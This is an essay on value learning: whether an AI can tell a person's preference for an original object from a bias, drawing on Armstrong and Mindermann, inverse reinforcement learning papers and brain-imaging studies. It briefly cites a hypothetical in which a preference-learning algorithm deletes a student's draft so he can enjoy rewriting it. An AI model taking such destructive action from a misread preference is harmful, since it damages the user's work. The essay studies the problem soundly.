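Some philosophers deny that this past matters when we appreciate a painting as art. A novel is distinct from its manuscript, and someone who reads a paperback has read the whole novel. On this view, a painting is also an abstract work that needs an object to carry it, but no particular one. An exact duplicate carries the work just as well, so it has everything worth appreciating as art.

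This objection is awkward for the collector who admires the artist's achievement. The duplicate shows her every decision the artist made, much as a good recording lets her admire a pianist without having been in the hall. Her admiration gives her a reason to care that the artist painted the picture and to study what he did. It gives her a reason to own the original only if she also wants a connection with him through the object. Her reason is then close to that of the other collector, who likes to think of the artist's hand.

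The objection is weaker against the rabbit's owner. She need not regard the rabbit as a work of art, and she may want it for the same kind of reason that Cohen wanted his eraser.

### Preferences that nobody can justify

An observer who uses these arguments to classify someone's preference makes the normative assumption that a preference is a value if a good enough reason supports it and a bias if none does. Matthes's remark about unwarranted bias is similar, but he is asking which objects deserve to be valued for their history, not how to infer what someone wants.

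Harmless tastes are a problem for this assumption. Suppose a woman always chooses a blue toothbrush over a green one and cannot say why. Nobody would conclude that she is making a mistake and should have the green one. A defender of the assumption might say that blue pleases her, and that pleasure is a good enough reason. But then almost every preference would be justified. The rabbit's owner could say that keeping the original pleases her, and so could someone who kept an old toy by reflex and felt relieved afterwards.

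The defender could instead demand a reason only when a preference is costly. This is a sensible way to decide when to question someone, but a poor test of what she wants. If the blue toothbrush goes up by a dollar and she still buys it, her preference hasn't become a mistake just because it costs more.

The assumption can also lead us to credit someone with a value he doesn't hold. Suppose a man inherits a painting from his grandmother and refuses an exact duplicate because he dislikes any change in his living room. Matthes could give him a good reason to keep the original, since it connects him with her. But the man never thinks about his grandmother, and a week after a swap he would not mind having the duplicate. He can therefore have a good reason to value the original without actually valuing it.

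Someone must also decide which reasons are good enough. Cohen was satisfied with his eraser's history and his own relation to it, while Matthes wants to know what value that history serves. Ordinary people also disagree. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* found a larger gap between the painting and its copy among Americans than among Indians, and a second study with 609 people found the same. A panel of Americans might therefore accept a reason that a panel of Indians found weak. The researchers doubt that a weaker belief in contagion explains the Indians' smaller gap, because other studies suggest that concern about contamination is, if anything, stronger in India.

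The owner could judge her own reasons, but her verdict would be part of her policy, as is everything she says. Even a machine that represented people's reasons would need a standard for grading them. Articulate people can find a reason for almost any habit, so a robot that judged preferences by the reasons people gave would let Cohen keep his eraser. It would replace the rabbit of a four-year-old who screams when someone takes it, because she cannot give a reason.

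## What people say and what brain scans show

People's answers to questions about what they want are part of their policy, so the impossibility theorem applies to those answers until someone decides which ones to trust. For example, an owner who cannot justify keeping an old toy can still say how she would feel about losing it, but someone must decide whether to trust her answer before using it as evidence of what she values. Armstrong has suggested several ways to decide.

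Two examples help compare his suggestions. The woman with the rabbit says she would regret losing it. A man has kept his boyhood baseball glove, pays to have it relaced every few years, and turns down an exact duplicate, but he says his attachment to it is silly.

### Taking regret at face value

A learner could assume that people who say they regret something are right to regret it. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong calls regret one of the main reasons we think we want particular things, usually the opposite of whatever we regret. Suppose the robot swaps the rabbit for the duplicate, and the owner finds out and wishes she had stopped it. The value pair and the bias pair both predict this reaction, since they predict everything she does. But if she cares only about qualities and costs, the swap saved her a repair fee and she has nothing to regret. Assuming she is right to regret the swap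 therefore rules out the bias pair.

So far the owner has only predicted her regret, and people can be wrong about how they will feel. To rely on her prediction, the robot must also assume that such predictions are accurate. It can't wait for actual regret either. If it made the swap without her knowledge, she would never regret it, and a robot that looked only for regret would conclude that it had done well.

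Regret also depends on what a person believes. An owner who thinks that something in the old stuffing calms her would sincerely regret the swap, and the robot would wrongly conclude that she cares about the rabbit's past. The robot could count only the regret that remains after she has seen the laboratory report, but some reflexes would also remain. A woman who has reached for the same toy for thirty years may feel a pang when she picks up the new one, even if she doesn't care which one she has.

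The man's case depends on Armstrong's distinction between regretting an outcome and regretting one's own decision, as in "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!" Regrets about decisions lead people to see themselves as partly irrational. If the man said this every time he paid for new laces, the assumption would favor the bias reading. But he has only called his attachment silly. If asked about losing the glove in a fire, he might say he would be heartbroken. A robot would then keep the glove if it relied on his regret, but replace it if it relied on his opinion of his own rationality.

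We have some reason to distrust people's opinions of their own rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases. They add that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that people don't have a good intuitive grasp of them. But the man says he is biased, and a blind spot would only explain why someone overlooks a bias. He may be right about himself, or he may just be embarrassed.

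### Statements about statements

People also lie, mislead and leave things out. A robot could learn to discount such statements from a database in which people had marked statements as true, false or partly true. Armstrong objects that the marks are human statements too. Someone who lies when he says "I am not racist" will probably also lie when asked whether that was true. If other people do the marking, their biases determine whose statements count.

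After listening to both owners, a panel of sentimental people might judge the woman's prediction sincere and attribute the man's remark to embarrassment. A panel of people who prefer few possessions might decide that she is exaggerating and he is being unusually honest. A third panel could judge between them, but its verdict might also depend on who was chosen to serve on it.

This regress is less of a problem for lies. If the man calls the glove worthless because he is haggling with a collector, there is a fact about what he really thinks, and other people can often discover it. But both owners may be sincere, and then the panels disagree about how well a sincere feeling indicates what someone wants.

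Armstrong imagines a system that collects many statements about values, and statements about those statements, and applies machine learning to them all. He doubts that we should accept the result as the definition of human values. He thinks it would have some use but would probably fail badly in some unusual cases. A perfect duplicate is an unusual case. Nobody has ever been offered one, so the system would have to extrapolate from remarks about ordinary replacements, which differ from the original in ways people can see or feel.

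A learner could also trust only what people say under good conditions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. He expects the first to be more truthful, but notes that we base such judgments on introspection and our own models of people. The man might call his glove silly when friends tease him and tell a computer at midnight that he could never part with it. Many people would believe what he told the computer, but others would say that he is maudlin when alone and sensible in company.

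### Starting from emotions and stories

Armstrong prefers to give the machine some categories before it studies what people say. People would first identify the emotions and the stories about themselves that they consider important, and train the machine to recognize them in others. It would not have to do this perfectly, since people themselves only do better than chance. The machine would then study many statements, ask questions, and work out which answers to rely on. Armstrong expects this to be more stable than letting the machine invent its own categories. He also hopes it could find subconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them.

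The woman is an easy case for this method. The machine would probably classify what she says about the hospital as affection and loyalty, and treat her predicted regret as a sign of something she values. The man's case depends on which categories people chose. If they included nostalgia and embarrassment, the machine could interpret "silly" as a shy way of admitting that he loves the glove. If they included compulsion, it might match "silly" to the way people often describe their compulsions and infer that he would be glad to lose his.

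Armstrong accepts that this method still amounts to humans answering questions. One advantage over labeling each case separately is that people have to choose the categories before anyone has heard of the glove, which makes it harder to choose them to get a particular verdict. But using a category such as "compulsion" still means taking a view about which feelings express what a person wants.

"He's being silly" is one of Armstrong's examples of a *model fragment*, a piece of the mental model people use to judge themselves and others. Fragments come to mind briefly and often contradict each other. Armstrong treats regret, trusted statements and stories as ways of getting at them. On this account, the man's remarks may come from two models, one in which the glove is sports equipment he no longer uses and another in which it is what he wore when his father taught him to catch. A robot that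 found both fragments would know him better but would still need a rule for choosing between them.

### Borrowing assumptions from psychology

Armstrong has also restated the impossibility result in terms of information. He argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behavior does, even if "behavior" means her full policy. A learner that knows only the policy must get the missing information from normative assumptions.

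Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes this argument more precise. A program can produce the sensible pair (*p*, *R*) by first producing the policy *π* and then working out the pair from it. Let K((*p*, *R*) | *π*) be the length of the shortest program for that second step. Up to a small correction,

K(*p*, *R*) ≤ K(*π*) + K((*p*, *R*) | *π*).

If the sensible pair takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the policy, the second step needs at least about 1,000 bits of information, which must come from assumptions.

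The argument depends on Conjecture 9, which claims that the sensible pair is longer than the policy. One might doubt this because behavior includes many details, such as how the owner's fingers twitch, that have nothing to do with her preferences or biases. A possible reply is that the greedy pair covers all her behavior, including the twitches, without listing any biases. But the earlier doubt about Conjecture 9 also applies here, since the shortest program for her behavior may already contain any biases that help generate it.

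Once the robot in the rabbit example has worked out the bonus *h*, it may need only one more bit of information to tell whether *h* belongs in the reward function or in the planner. It can't get that bit by watching the owner for longer.

Armstrong tentatively suggests that a machine that already understood human concepts could get such information from psychology research. It might need only a short instruction to read a collection of that research and treat it as roughly true. The collection could be very large, so the instruction might supply many assumptions at once. This could work well for some biases. A learner that read about the gambler's fallacy would find it labeled a bias and would also find the reason, which is that earlier flips do not affect a fair coin.

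A learner that looked up originals and duplicates would probably find the paper by Hood and Bloom. In the first sentence of their abstract, they write that adults "value" artworks, sentimental possessions and memorabilia more than perfect duplicates. In the second, they say they will explore the origins of "this bias" in young children, though they have given no argument that the adults are mistaken. They later report that children often valued an object that had belonged to the Queen above a copy but "showed no such bias" for another sort of valuable object, and they end by describing the children's "attachments to individuals."

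Hood and Bloom wanted to know how early the preference appears and which objects bring it out, so they didn't need to settle whether it is an error or a value. The learner has to decide what to do with the rabbit. If it takes "bias" to mean an error, it will put *h* in the planner and replace the rabbit, based only on a word that two psychologists chose for another purpose. If it gives more weight to the word "value," it will repair the rabbit with just as little justification. If it takes "bias" to mean a systematic tendency, it will learn only that the preference is common.

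Reading more papers would give the learner more labels, but not necessarily more arguments for them. People who understand human concepts and know this research still disagree about originals. The learner would also get a different impression from a collection of philosophy that included Cohen's defense of his eraser than from a collection of experiments on irrational choice. Whoever selects the machine's reading, including the vast amount of text from which language models learn human judgments, may therefore decide the rabbit's case without having thought about it.

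### Rembrandts in a scanner

A learner could instead examine what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong points out that direct access to someone's internal model differs from his other proposals, because two systems can have identical outputs and still use different models. Such access would therefore provide evidence that the policy does not.

Brain scanners offer a crude version of this access. Huang, Bridge and colleagues (2011; also in *Brain and Art*, edited by Segev, Martinez and Zatorre) used one to study how people respond when they hear that a painting is authentic. They recruited 14 people in their twenties who admired Rembrandt but rarely went to museums. Each participant viewed 50 portraits in the scanner for 15 seconds apiece. Rembrandt had painted half of them, and the rest were by pupils, followers or forgers.

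Before each portrait appeared, a recording announced either "This is authentic" or "This is a copy." For each portrait, seven participants heard one announcement and the other seven heard the opposite, so half of the announcements were false and both labels applied to the same pictures.

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate how active each part of the brain is. The announcements did not change how strongly the visual areas responded. But hearing "copy" increased activity in several other regions, including the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, which earlier research had linked to weighing several hypotheses at once. Activity in the frontopolar cortex also followed activity in the visual areas more closely. Many participants said that when they heard "copy," they searched the picture for flaws. In *Revealing Rembrandt*, Parker (2014), one of the researchers,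 thinks it reasonable to suppose that the frontopolar cortex directs the visual areas in this search, though the measurements cannot show which region influences the other.

The label "authentic" modestly increased activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which responds to rewards such as pleasant food and money. Huang and colleagues write that this "presumably" reflects a rise in the artwork's perceived value. The evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence for the effects of "copy." Researchers who test thousands of places in the brain will find some differences by chance, and the map that shows this increase does not correct for that. The text also reports the significant effect on one side of the brain, while the figure caption reports it on the other.

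The experiment also differs from the rabbit's case in ways that would matter even if the result were solid. The participants saw only digital images, never an original painting. A "copy" was another artist's work in Rembrandt's style and could well be worse, so it was sensible to look for flaws. The participants also did not have to choose between paintings or give anything up.

Suppose a better experiment used an original and its exact duplicate, and the word "original" increased activity in the same region. All three readings could explain this. A woman may enjoy an object more when she thinks it is the original because she values its history, because she expects it to have some special quality, or because she has learned to feel a thrill at the word "original."

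The search for flaws is more informative, because it suggests that some people expect a copy to be visibly worse. If scans and questions showed that the rabbit's owner kept examining the duplicate for faults, the robot would have reason to suspect a false belief, and could then show her that the duplicate has none. Evidence about how she decides can therefore help to identify a mistake, provided that everyone agrees it is one.

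Matthes (2012), in *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability*, discusses the Rembrandt study and asks whether our interest in authentic things is justified or just an inherent bias. He thinks an object's authenticity should prompt us to ask whether it is valuable in a distinctive way. Hoarders never ask this. They treat everything they have handled as a relic and so, he writes, "mistake distinctions among objects for distinctions in value." A hoarder's orbitofrontal cortex might respond to an old receipt just as the owner's responds to her rabbit. Someone who thought that only the hoarder was making a mistake would then need a reason other than the brain scans.

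### Two reasons to call a bet

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, the observer knows the whole procedure by which a player decides, which is far more than a brain scan shows. Alice must either call, matching Bob's bet and comparing cards, or fold, giving up the hand. She has a full house of kings and tens. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob might hold would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently.

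Alice may want to win Bob's money. She may also want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by losing to him. Her best move depends both on her goal and on whether she goes by the cards or by Bob's confidence:

| | Goes by the cards and expects to win | Goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | Calls | Folds |
| Wants to lose | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, an observer who sees only that decision cannot tell whether she wants to win and expects to, or wants to lose and expects to. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs she could be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this situation, but someone who read the code would say that Alice wants money if she is running the first and wants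 Bob if she is running the second.

An observer could also wait for a hand in which Alice knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice for a human Alice, but they add that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the post they cite on this point, considers an Alice who is not human.

### What an internal state means

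Reading the code works only if its variables mean what their names suggest. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers a part of Alice's program whose output depends on how confident Bob looks. A programmer may have labeled it an estimate of Bob's hand. But if Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, she would take his confidence as a sign of weak cards, and a fold that seemed to be an attempt to save money would be an attempt to lose.

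More detail can make one interpretation much more plausible than another. If that part of the program changes to match Bob's cards more closely whenever he reveals them, it is probably an estimate of his hand. Armstrong argues that when a system is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its parts make sense.

Armstrong also gives an example in which Alice, who is bad at learning, plays Codenames, a game in which a partner gives a one-word clue to a hidden target. Bob says "aquatic" to make her choose "dolphin," but her model of how Bob associates words leads her to "New York," and each correction makes the model worse. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or trying to lose. Armstrong would lean toward thinking she was trying to win if the faulty part belonged to a larger model that she used whenever she saw or thought about Bob.

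The same kind of evidence could reveal a false belief about the rabbit. Suppose researchers found a state in the owner's brain that grew weaker when she read that the duplicate was equally soft, and stronger when someone told her the report was wrong. It would be reasonable to call that state a belief about softness. It is harder to tell a value from a reflex. Imagine that her brain ran this short program:

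1. Add up the softness and smell of each rabbit and subtract its cost.
2. Add 0.3 if the rabbit is the original.
3. Choose the rabbit with the higher total.

On the value reading, the first two steps calculate what the owner wants and the third acts on it. On the decision-error reading, only the first step calculates what she wants, and the second distorts her choice. Both readings describe the same program, whereas Alice's two goals required different programs. Someone who understood every step of the owner's decision might therefore still not know which steps calculate what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss this case.

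A real brain has far more structure than this. The second step might draw on her memories of the hospital and shape her plans, or it might be an isolated response to a familiar object. Most people would call the connected response a value and the isolated one a reflex, and they may well be right. But they would be relying on a rule that wants are connected to memories and plans, and they would not have got that rule from the scans.

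Brain scans have the same problem with names. Armstrong suggests that brain imaging can help connect brain activity with its meaning, because it shows to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts. Researchers learned to associate the orbitofrontal cortex with reward partly by studying pleasant food and gambling, where hardly anyone doubts what people want. When they use the same label for a response to a portrait or an old toy, they assume the label means the same thing there.

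Suppose researchers scanned the man with the glove and found a strong reward response when he held it and equally strong disapproval when he thought about the cost of new laces. The reward response might show what he wants, and the disapproval might be left over from years of teasing. Or the disapproval might reflect his considered view, and the reward response might be a habit he would like to lose.

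## What reward-learning algorithms assume

Most preference-learning algorithms infer what a person wants from her choices. To do this, they use a rule that connects wants to actions, and an engineer has to supply that rule or pick the data from which the algorithm learns it.

To compare such rules, suppose the rabbit's owner is slightly less consistent than before. When the repair and the duplicate are both free, she keeps the original 82 times out of 100. The methods below come from research that did not involve originals, so applying them to her extends that work.

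### Noisy rationality

A common rule is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake. For two options,

P(original) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × gap)).

The gap is the reward for keeping the original minus the reward for taking the duplicate. The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and at a very high *β* she almost never slips. The formula is easier to use in terms of log-odds:

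ln(P / (1 − P)) = *β* × gap.

The owner's odds are 82 to 18, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.5. Developers use the same formula when they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a language model's answers.

Her choices determine only the product of *β* and the gap. A *β* of 5 with a gap of 0.3 and a *β* of 15 with a gap of 0.1 both give 1.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) follows the common convention of setting the noise scale to 1, which multiplies the estimated reward by *β*. The program would then report a gap of 1.5. Prices can determine the scale if the robot knows what money is worth to her. For example, if a fee of 0.15 lowers her rate of repairs to 68 percent and a fee of 0.3 lowers it to 50 percent, the robot can work out that *β* is 5 and the gap is 0.3.

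Her choices still don't determine whether the 0.3 is a value. As in Xing's analysis, the program counts any steady push toward one option as reward, because the formula has no separate term for such a push. An engineer could add one, *d*, so that the log-odds become *β* × gap + *d*. A gap of zero and a *d* of 1.5 would then fit her choices just as well, so leaving *d* out is the normative assumption.

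The 18 choices of the duplicate may have been slips, but economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually assume that the person acts on something the observer cannot see. For example, the old rabbit may have smelled damp on those days and been right to take the duplicate. The same formula also describes someone who gets a bonus for being unpredictable.

A good fit is no evidence that the formula describes how the owner chooses, because the formula can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The logarithm of each action's probability always works as the reward function. For the owner, this assigns −0.2 to the original and −1.7 to the duplicate, a difference of 1.5. This reward function resembles the greedy pair, since it rewards her for doing whatever she tends to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that if a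 person does not choose in the assumed way, the recovered reward need not equal their real one.

### How wrong the rule can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from an assumed rule before the learner draws a false conclusion. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can have the wrong *β* and still rank all policies correctly. If it only has to find the best policy, people may choose in almost any way, as long as they have some chance of taking every action and take the best one most often in each situation. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can draw a false conclusion if people depart from it at all.

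On either bias reading, the owner breaks the condition about the best action. Suppose the fee is 0.1 and she cares only about qualities. Repairing is then worse by 0.1, and a noisily rational person with a *β* of 5 would repair 38 percent of the time. But the bias adds 0.3 in favor of repairing, so she repairs 73 percent of the time. The learner infers that repairing is better because she does it more often.

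*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner with nearly the right *discount rate*, which sets how much less a person cares about later rewards, may not end up with nearly the right preferences. The paper measures how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. However small the error in the discount rate, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. The same is true of small errors about what each action leads to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably be enough to learn nearly the right preferences.

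The discount rate matters for the rabbit because the owner pays for the repair today and enjoys the result for years. The less the robot assumes she cares about future years, the stronger the attachment it has to infer to explain the fee. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so the robot could easily assume the wrong rate.

These are worst-case results, and some matter less than others in the case of the rabbit's owner. Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in behavior can accompany a complete reversal of preferences. For example, a person who slightly prefers the original may choose it 51 percent of the time, while a person who slightly prefers the duplicate may choose the original 49 percent of the time. But a few errors in the record would not turn 82 percent into 49 percent.

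Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper suggests that a learner might avoid some failures by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the true one is still among them. That condition is hard to guarantee when the choices involve original objects. An engineer who considered only functions of an object's observable qualities would make the problem easier, but would also rule out, before the robot had observed any choices, the possibility that people value originality itself.

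### Adding biases by name

Engineers can also write particular biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In a simple version, the value a person places on a reward is its amount divided by one plus the number of days she must wait. She then takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now.

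In the main example, Alice walks through a small town looking for lunch. On one walk she heads toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. She may have preferred donuts all along, or she may have wanted the café and given in to temptation. The program models what she might want, which places she might believe are open, how strongly temptation affects her, and whether she foresees it. If she does, she might take a longer route to avoid it.

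Evans and colleagues gave the program three of a woman's walks, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 59 percent to her preferring the café, although she had gone there less often. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 percent said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is compatible with an even split, so it only weakly supports the program's answer.

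Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judgments because they had no other measure of what Alice wanted. They listed finding another standard as a priority for later work. This check would be less useful for originals, since human judges disagree about them.

A reward-learning algorithm that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. He starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An algorithm that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night. It might even delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

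### A term for contagion

An engineer who had read about Monroe's sweater might add a term for a belief in contagion. Let *v* be what the rabbit's history is worth to the owner, and let *c* be the push that comes from this belief. Prices have shown that the two add up to 0.3:

*v* + *c* = 0.3.

Evans and colleagues initially treated all values in a parameter's range as equally likely. If the engineer does the same here, and each range runs from 0 to at least 0.3, every split remains equally likely after any number of offers. On average, the program assigns 0.15 to the rabbit's history. Without *c*, it would assign the full 0.3.

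Each further bias that the engineer names reduces the share again. A robot that maximizes the owner's expected reward pays for a repair when the average credited to history is higher than the fee. With a fee of 0.1, it would act as follows:

| Terms in the model | Average credited to history | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.3 | Repairs |
| History and contagion | 0.15 | Repairs |
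| History, contagion and an ownership reflex | 0.1 | Either |
| History, contagion, an ownership reflex and a dislike of change | 0.075 | Replaces |

The owner makes the same choices in every row, but the robot replaces her rabbit in the last row because the engineer thought of a third bias.

Different ranges would give different averages. If the engineer decided that contagion could account for at most 0.1, the value attributed to history in the second row would be 0.25. Correcting the owner's belief, as in the proposed sweater experiment, could show that *c* is small, but it would not show whether the ownership reflex or the dislike of change is small.

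Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) report in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that omitting a term for altruism from a model of generosity makes it misclassify concern for others as a dislike of inequality. They asked people to choose between random divisions of money and compared 526 formulas for what the choosers might want. Such choices can separate the two motives because an altruist may give money to someone who is already richer, whereas a person who only dislikes inequality will not. No set of fees and toys can separate *v* from *c* in this way, because only their sum affects her choices.

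A robot might learn more by considering a person's other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that we can infer many of a person's values from her other values. In one example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. De Font-Reaulx divides the value of an outcome into what it is worth in itself and the difference the person expects it to make to other things she cares about.

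For the rabbit, the 0.3 belongs in the first part on the value reading and in the second on the false-belief reading, where the owner wrongly expects the original to help her sleep better than the duplicate would. Suppose the robot learns that she also keeps her grandmother's cracked bowl and prefers handwritten letters to scans. These choices could reflect a general concern for history, but a person who believed that objects absorb something from their owners would probably make them too. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should help people get things they want only because of a false belief, such as cigarettes that a smoker thinks are harmless.

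### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid listing biases. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then used it to infer the reward from behavior. They knew about the impossibility theorem, so they asked how well this method could work with a few general assumptions.

The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. Someone who consistently pursues the opposite of what she wants also fits that assumption, so they tried two more assumptions separately. One version of the program started with a network that planned almost perfectly and adjusted it to fit the person's behavior. The other learned how the person plans from tasks in which the researchers already knew what she wanted.

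They tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn if it relied on the reward function the program had learned:

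| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Known rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The person plans almost perfectly, with details learned | 86.4% |
| The same learning without the near-perfect starting point | 2.6% |

Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, a program with an almost exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. They concluded that approximate planning reduced performance by more than learning the biases improved it. Learning looks better in their full results, where the almost exact planner did very badly with some of the simulated people who chose partly at random.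 Its average over all twelve types was 71.9 percent, lower than that of either learned planner.

The jump from 2.6 to 86.4 percent shows that a weak assumption can help a lot. The assumption rules out the account in which the owner hates her rabbit and looks after it by mistake. But it also favors treating her preference for the original rabbit as a value rather than a bias. A perfect planner with a bonus for the original in its reward function already fits an owner who always repairs at a fee below 0.3, so the program stays at its starting point and never tries putting the bonus in the planner instead.

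The other version needs tasks with known rewards, and it is hard to see where to find such tasks involving originals. Errands and board games involve no originals, so a planner learned from them would contain no bias toward originals, and the program would again attribute the full 0.3 to reward. Tasks that involve choosing between an original and its duplicate would be more relevant, but before an engineer can write down the reward for such a task, someone has to decide whether the object's history counts toward it.

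A researcher could avoid this problem by putting the rabbit next to another object, promising the owner ten dollars for pointing to the heavier one, and assuring her that she will keep the rabbit whatever she says. If she kept pointing to the rabbit when she could feel that it was lighter, that would be good evidence of a reflex, since a woman who values the rabbit's history gains nothing by giving the wrong answer. If she answered correctly every time, she might still have a reflex that appears only when someone offers to take the rabbit away. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

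More recent work makes the assumption about competence explicit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several people who may all perform badly. For each person, someone sets a limit on how much reward that person's behavior could be losing. The program then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Kim and colleagues proved that with a suitable variety of people, this can come close to identifying the reward functions that make the best behavior optimal, even if nobody behaves nearly that well.

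Suppose an owner always repairs when the fee is 0.1, which means she loses nothing on the value reading and 0.1 on the bias reading. If an engineer limits her assumed loss to 0.05, the program rules out the bias reading, but with a limit of 0.1 or more, both readings remain. Adding other owners can narrow the set of reward functions, but each new owner needs a limit too. The guarantees from Kim and colleagues require that no limit is strict enough to rule out the true reward function, and nobody can check this for the rabbit's owner without knowing how much she values its history.

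### Judgments from language models

A language model can supply assumptions that no engineer has written down, because it has learned from a great many remarks about who is loyal, sentimental or being silly. A robot could query it about the rabbit's owner. The model would almost certainly avoid the degenerate pairs, because people seldom describe a woman who mends an old toy as someone who hates it. It could also take into account her stay in the hospital and what she says about the rabbit, which most reward-learning programs cannot represent.

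*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model for a narrower task. A person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. As with *β* and the gap, her demonstrations reveal only the product of how much attention she paid to the laptop and how much it matters to her.

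Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It identifies the uncertain feature to the person and prompts her for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. A language model estimates in advance which features are likely to matter. In tests with simulated and real arms, these targeted requests helped the robot recover the reward better than random ones did.

The method works well for oversights, but it would miss a steady bias. The owner keeps the original so consistently that the robot would infer that she cares about its history and ask her about something else. The language model also affects which questions the robot asks. If the model does not predict that an object's history will matter, the robot is unlikely to ask about it.

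A robot could instead ask a language model how likely it is that the owner values the rabbit's history. Let *p* be the answer and *f* the fee, and suppose the history is worth either 0.3 or nothing to her. A robot that maximizes her expected reward will repair the rabbit if

*p* × 0.3 > *f*.

If the model's answer is 70 percent, the robot repairs the rabbit at a fee of 0.1 and replaces it at a fee of 0.25. At the higher fee, it would repair the rabbit only if the answer were above 83 percent, so a fairly small change in the answer could lead the robot to replace the owner's rabbit.

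Such a change might come from the wording of the question. "The rabbit that went to the hospital with her" invites a different answer from "a worn toy with an identical replacement." The change might also come from the later stage of training in which people rate the model's answers, since raters who like sentimental answers will push the model toward the value reading. An engineer can test for the first problem by wording the question in many different ways. An answer that stays the same doesn't depend on the wording, but it may still be mistaken.

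Comparing the model with human judges, as Evans and colleagues did with their program, would show how well the model predicts what people think of the owner. If 60 percent of the judges call her preference a value, a perfectly accurate model will output 60 percent. For the robot to treat this number as the probability that her preference is a value, someone must assume that each judge's opinion is equally good evidence about her.

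### When modest assumptions are enough

An engineer could reply that preference learners work well in practice without settling questions like these. In the grid world, a near-perfect starting point was enough to make the program work. A learner that assumes noisy rationality finds the best policy for anyone who picks the best action more often than any other, however unreliable she is otherwise. The route planner that learned from Google Maps trips did not need a complete theory of drivers' mistakes.

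*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who choose between two actions without knowing all the facts, and suggests that their preferences are easier to learn when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, a doctor who starts treatment whenever the chance of disease is above 10 percent reveals that she considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer can identify such trade-offs exactly even if the person does not decide optimally.

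Biases can be informative too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would stay away from a hole whatever she wanted, so an observer would learn nothing about her preferences from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more, so an observer who knows that she is an optimist can learn which reward she prefers.

This reply works well for many applications but less well for originals, because better measurement doesn't rule out either reading. Suppose the robot mixes up the two rabbits, and the owner will pay up to 0.15 for one that has an even chance of being the original. Her offer confirms that her planner values the original at 0.3, but she would make the same offer if her planner added the bonus by mistake. Similarly, the optimist's path is informative only because the observer already knows about her bias, whereas the robot still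 has to find out whether the owner is biased.

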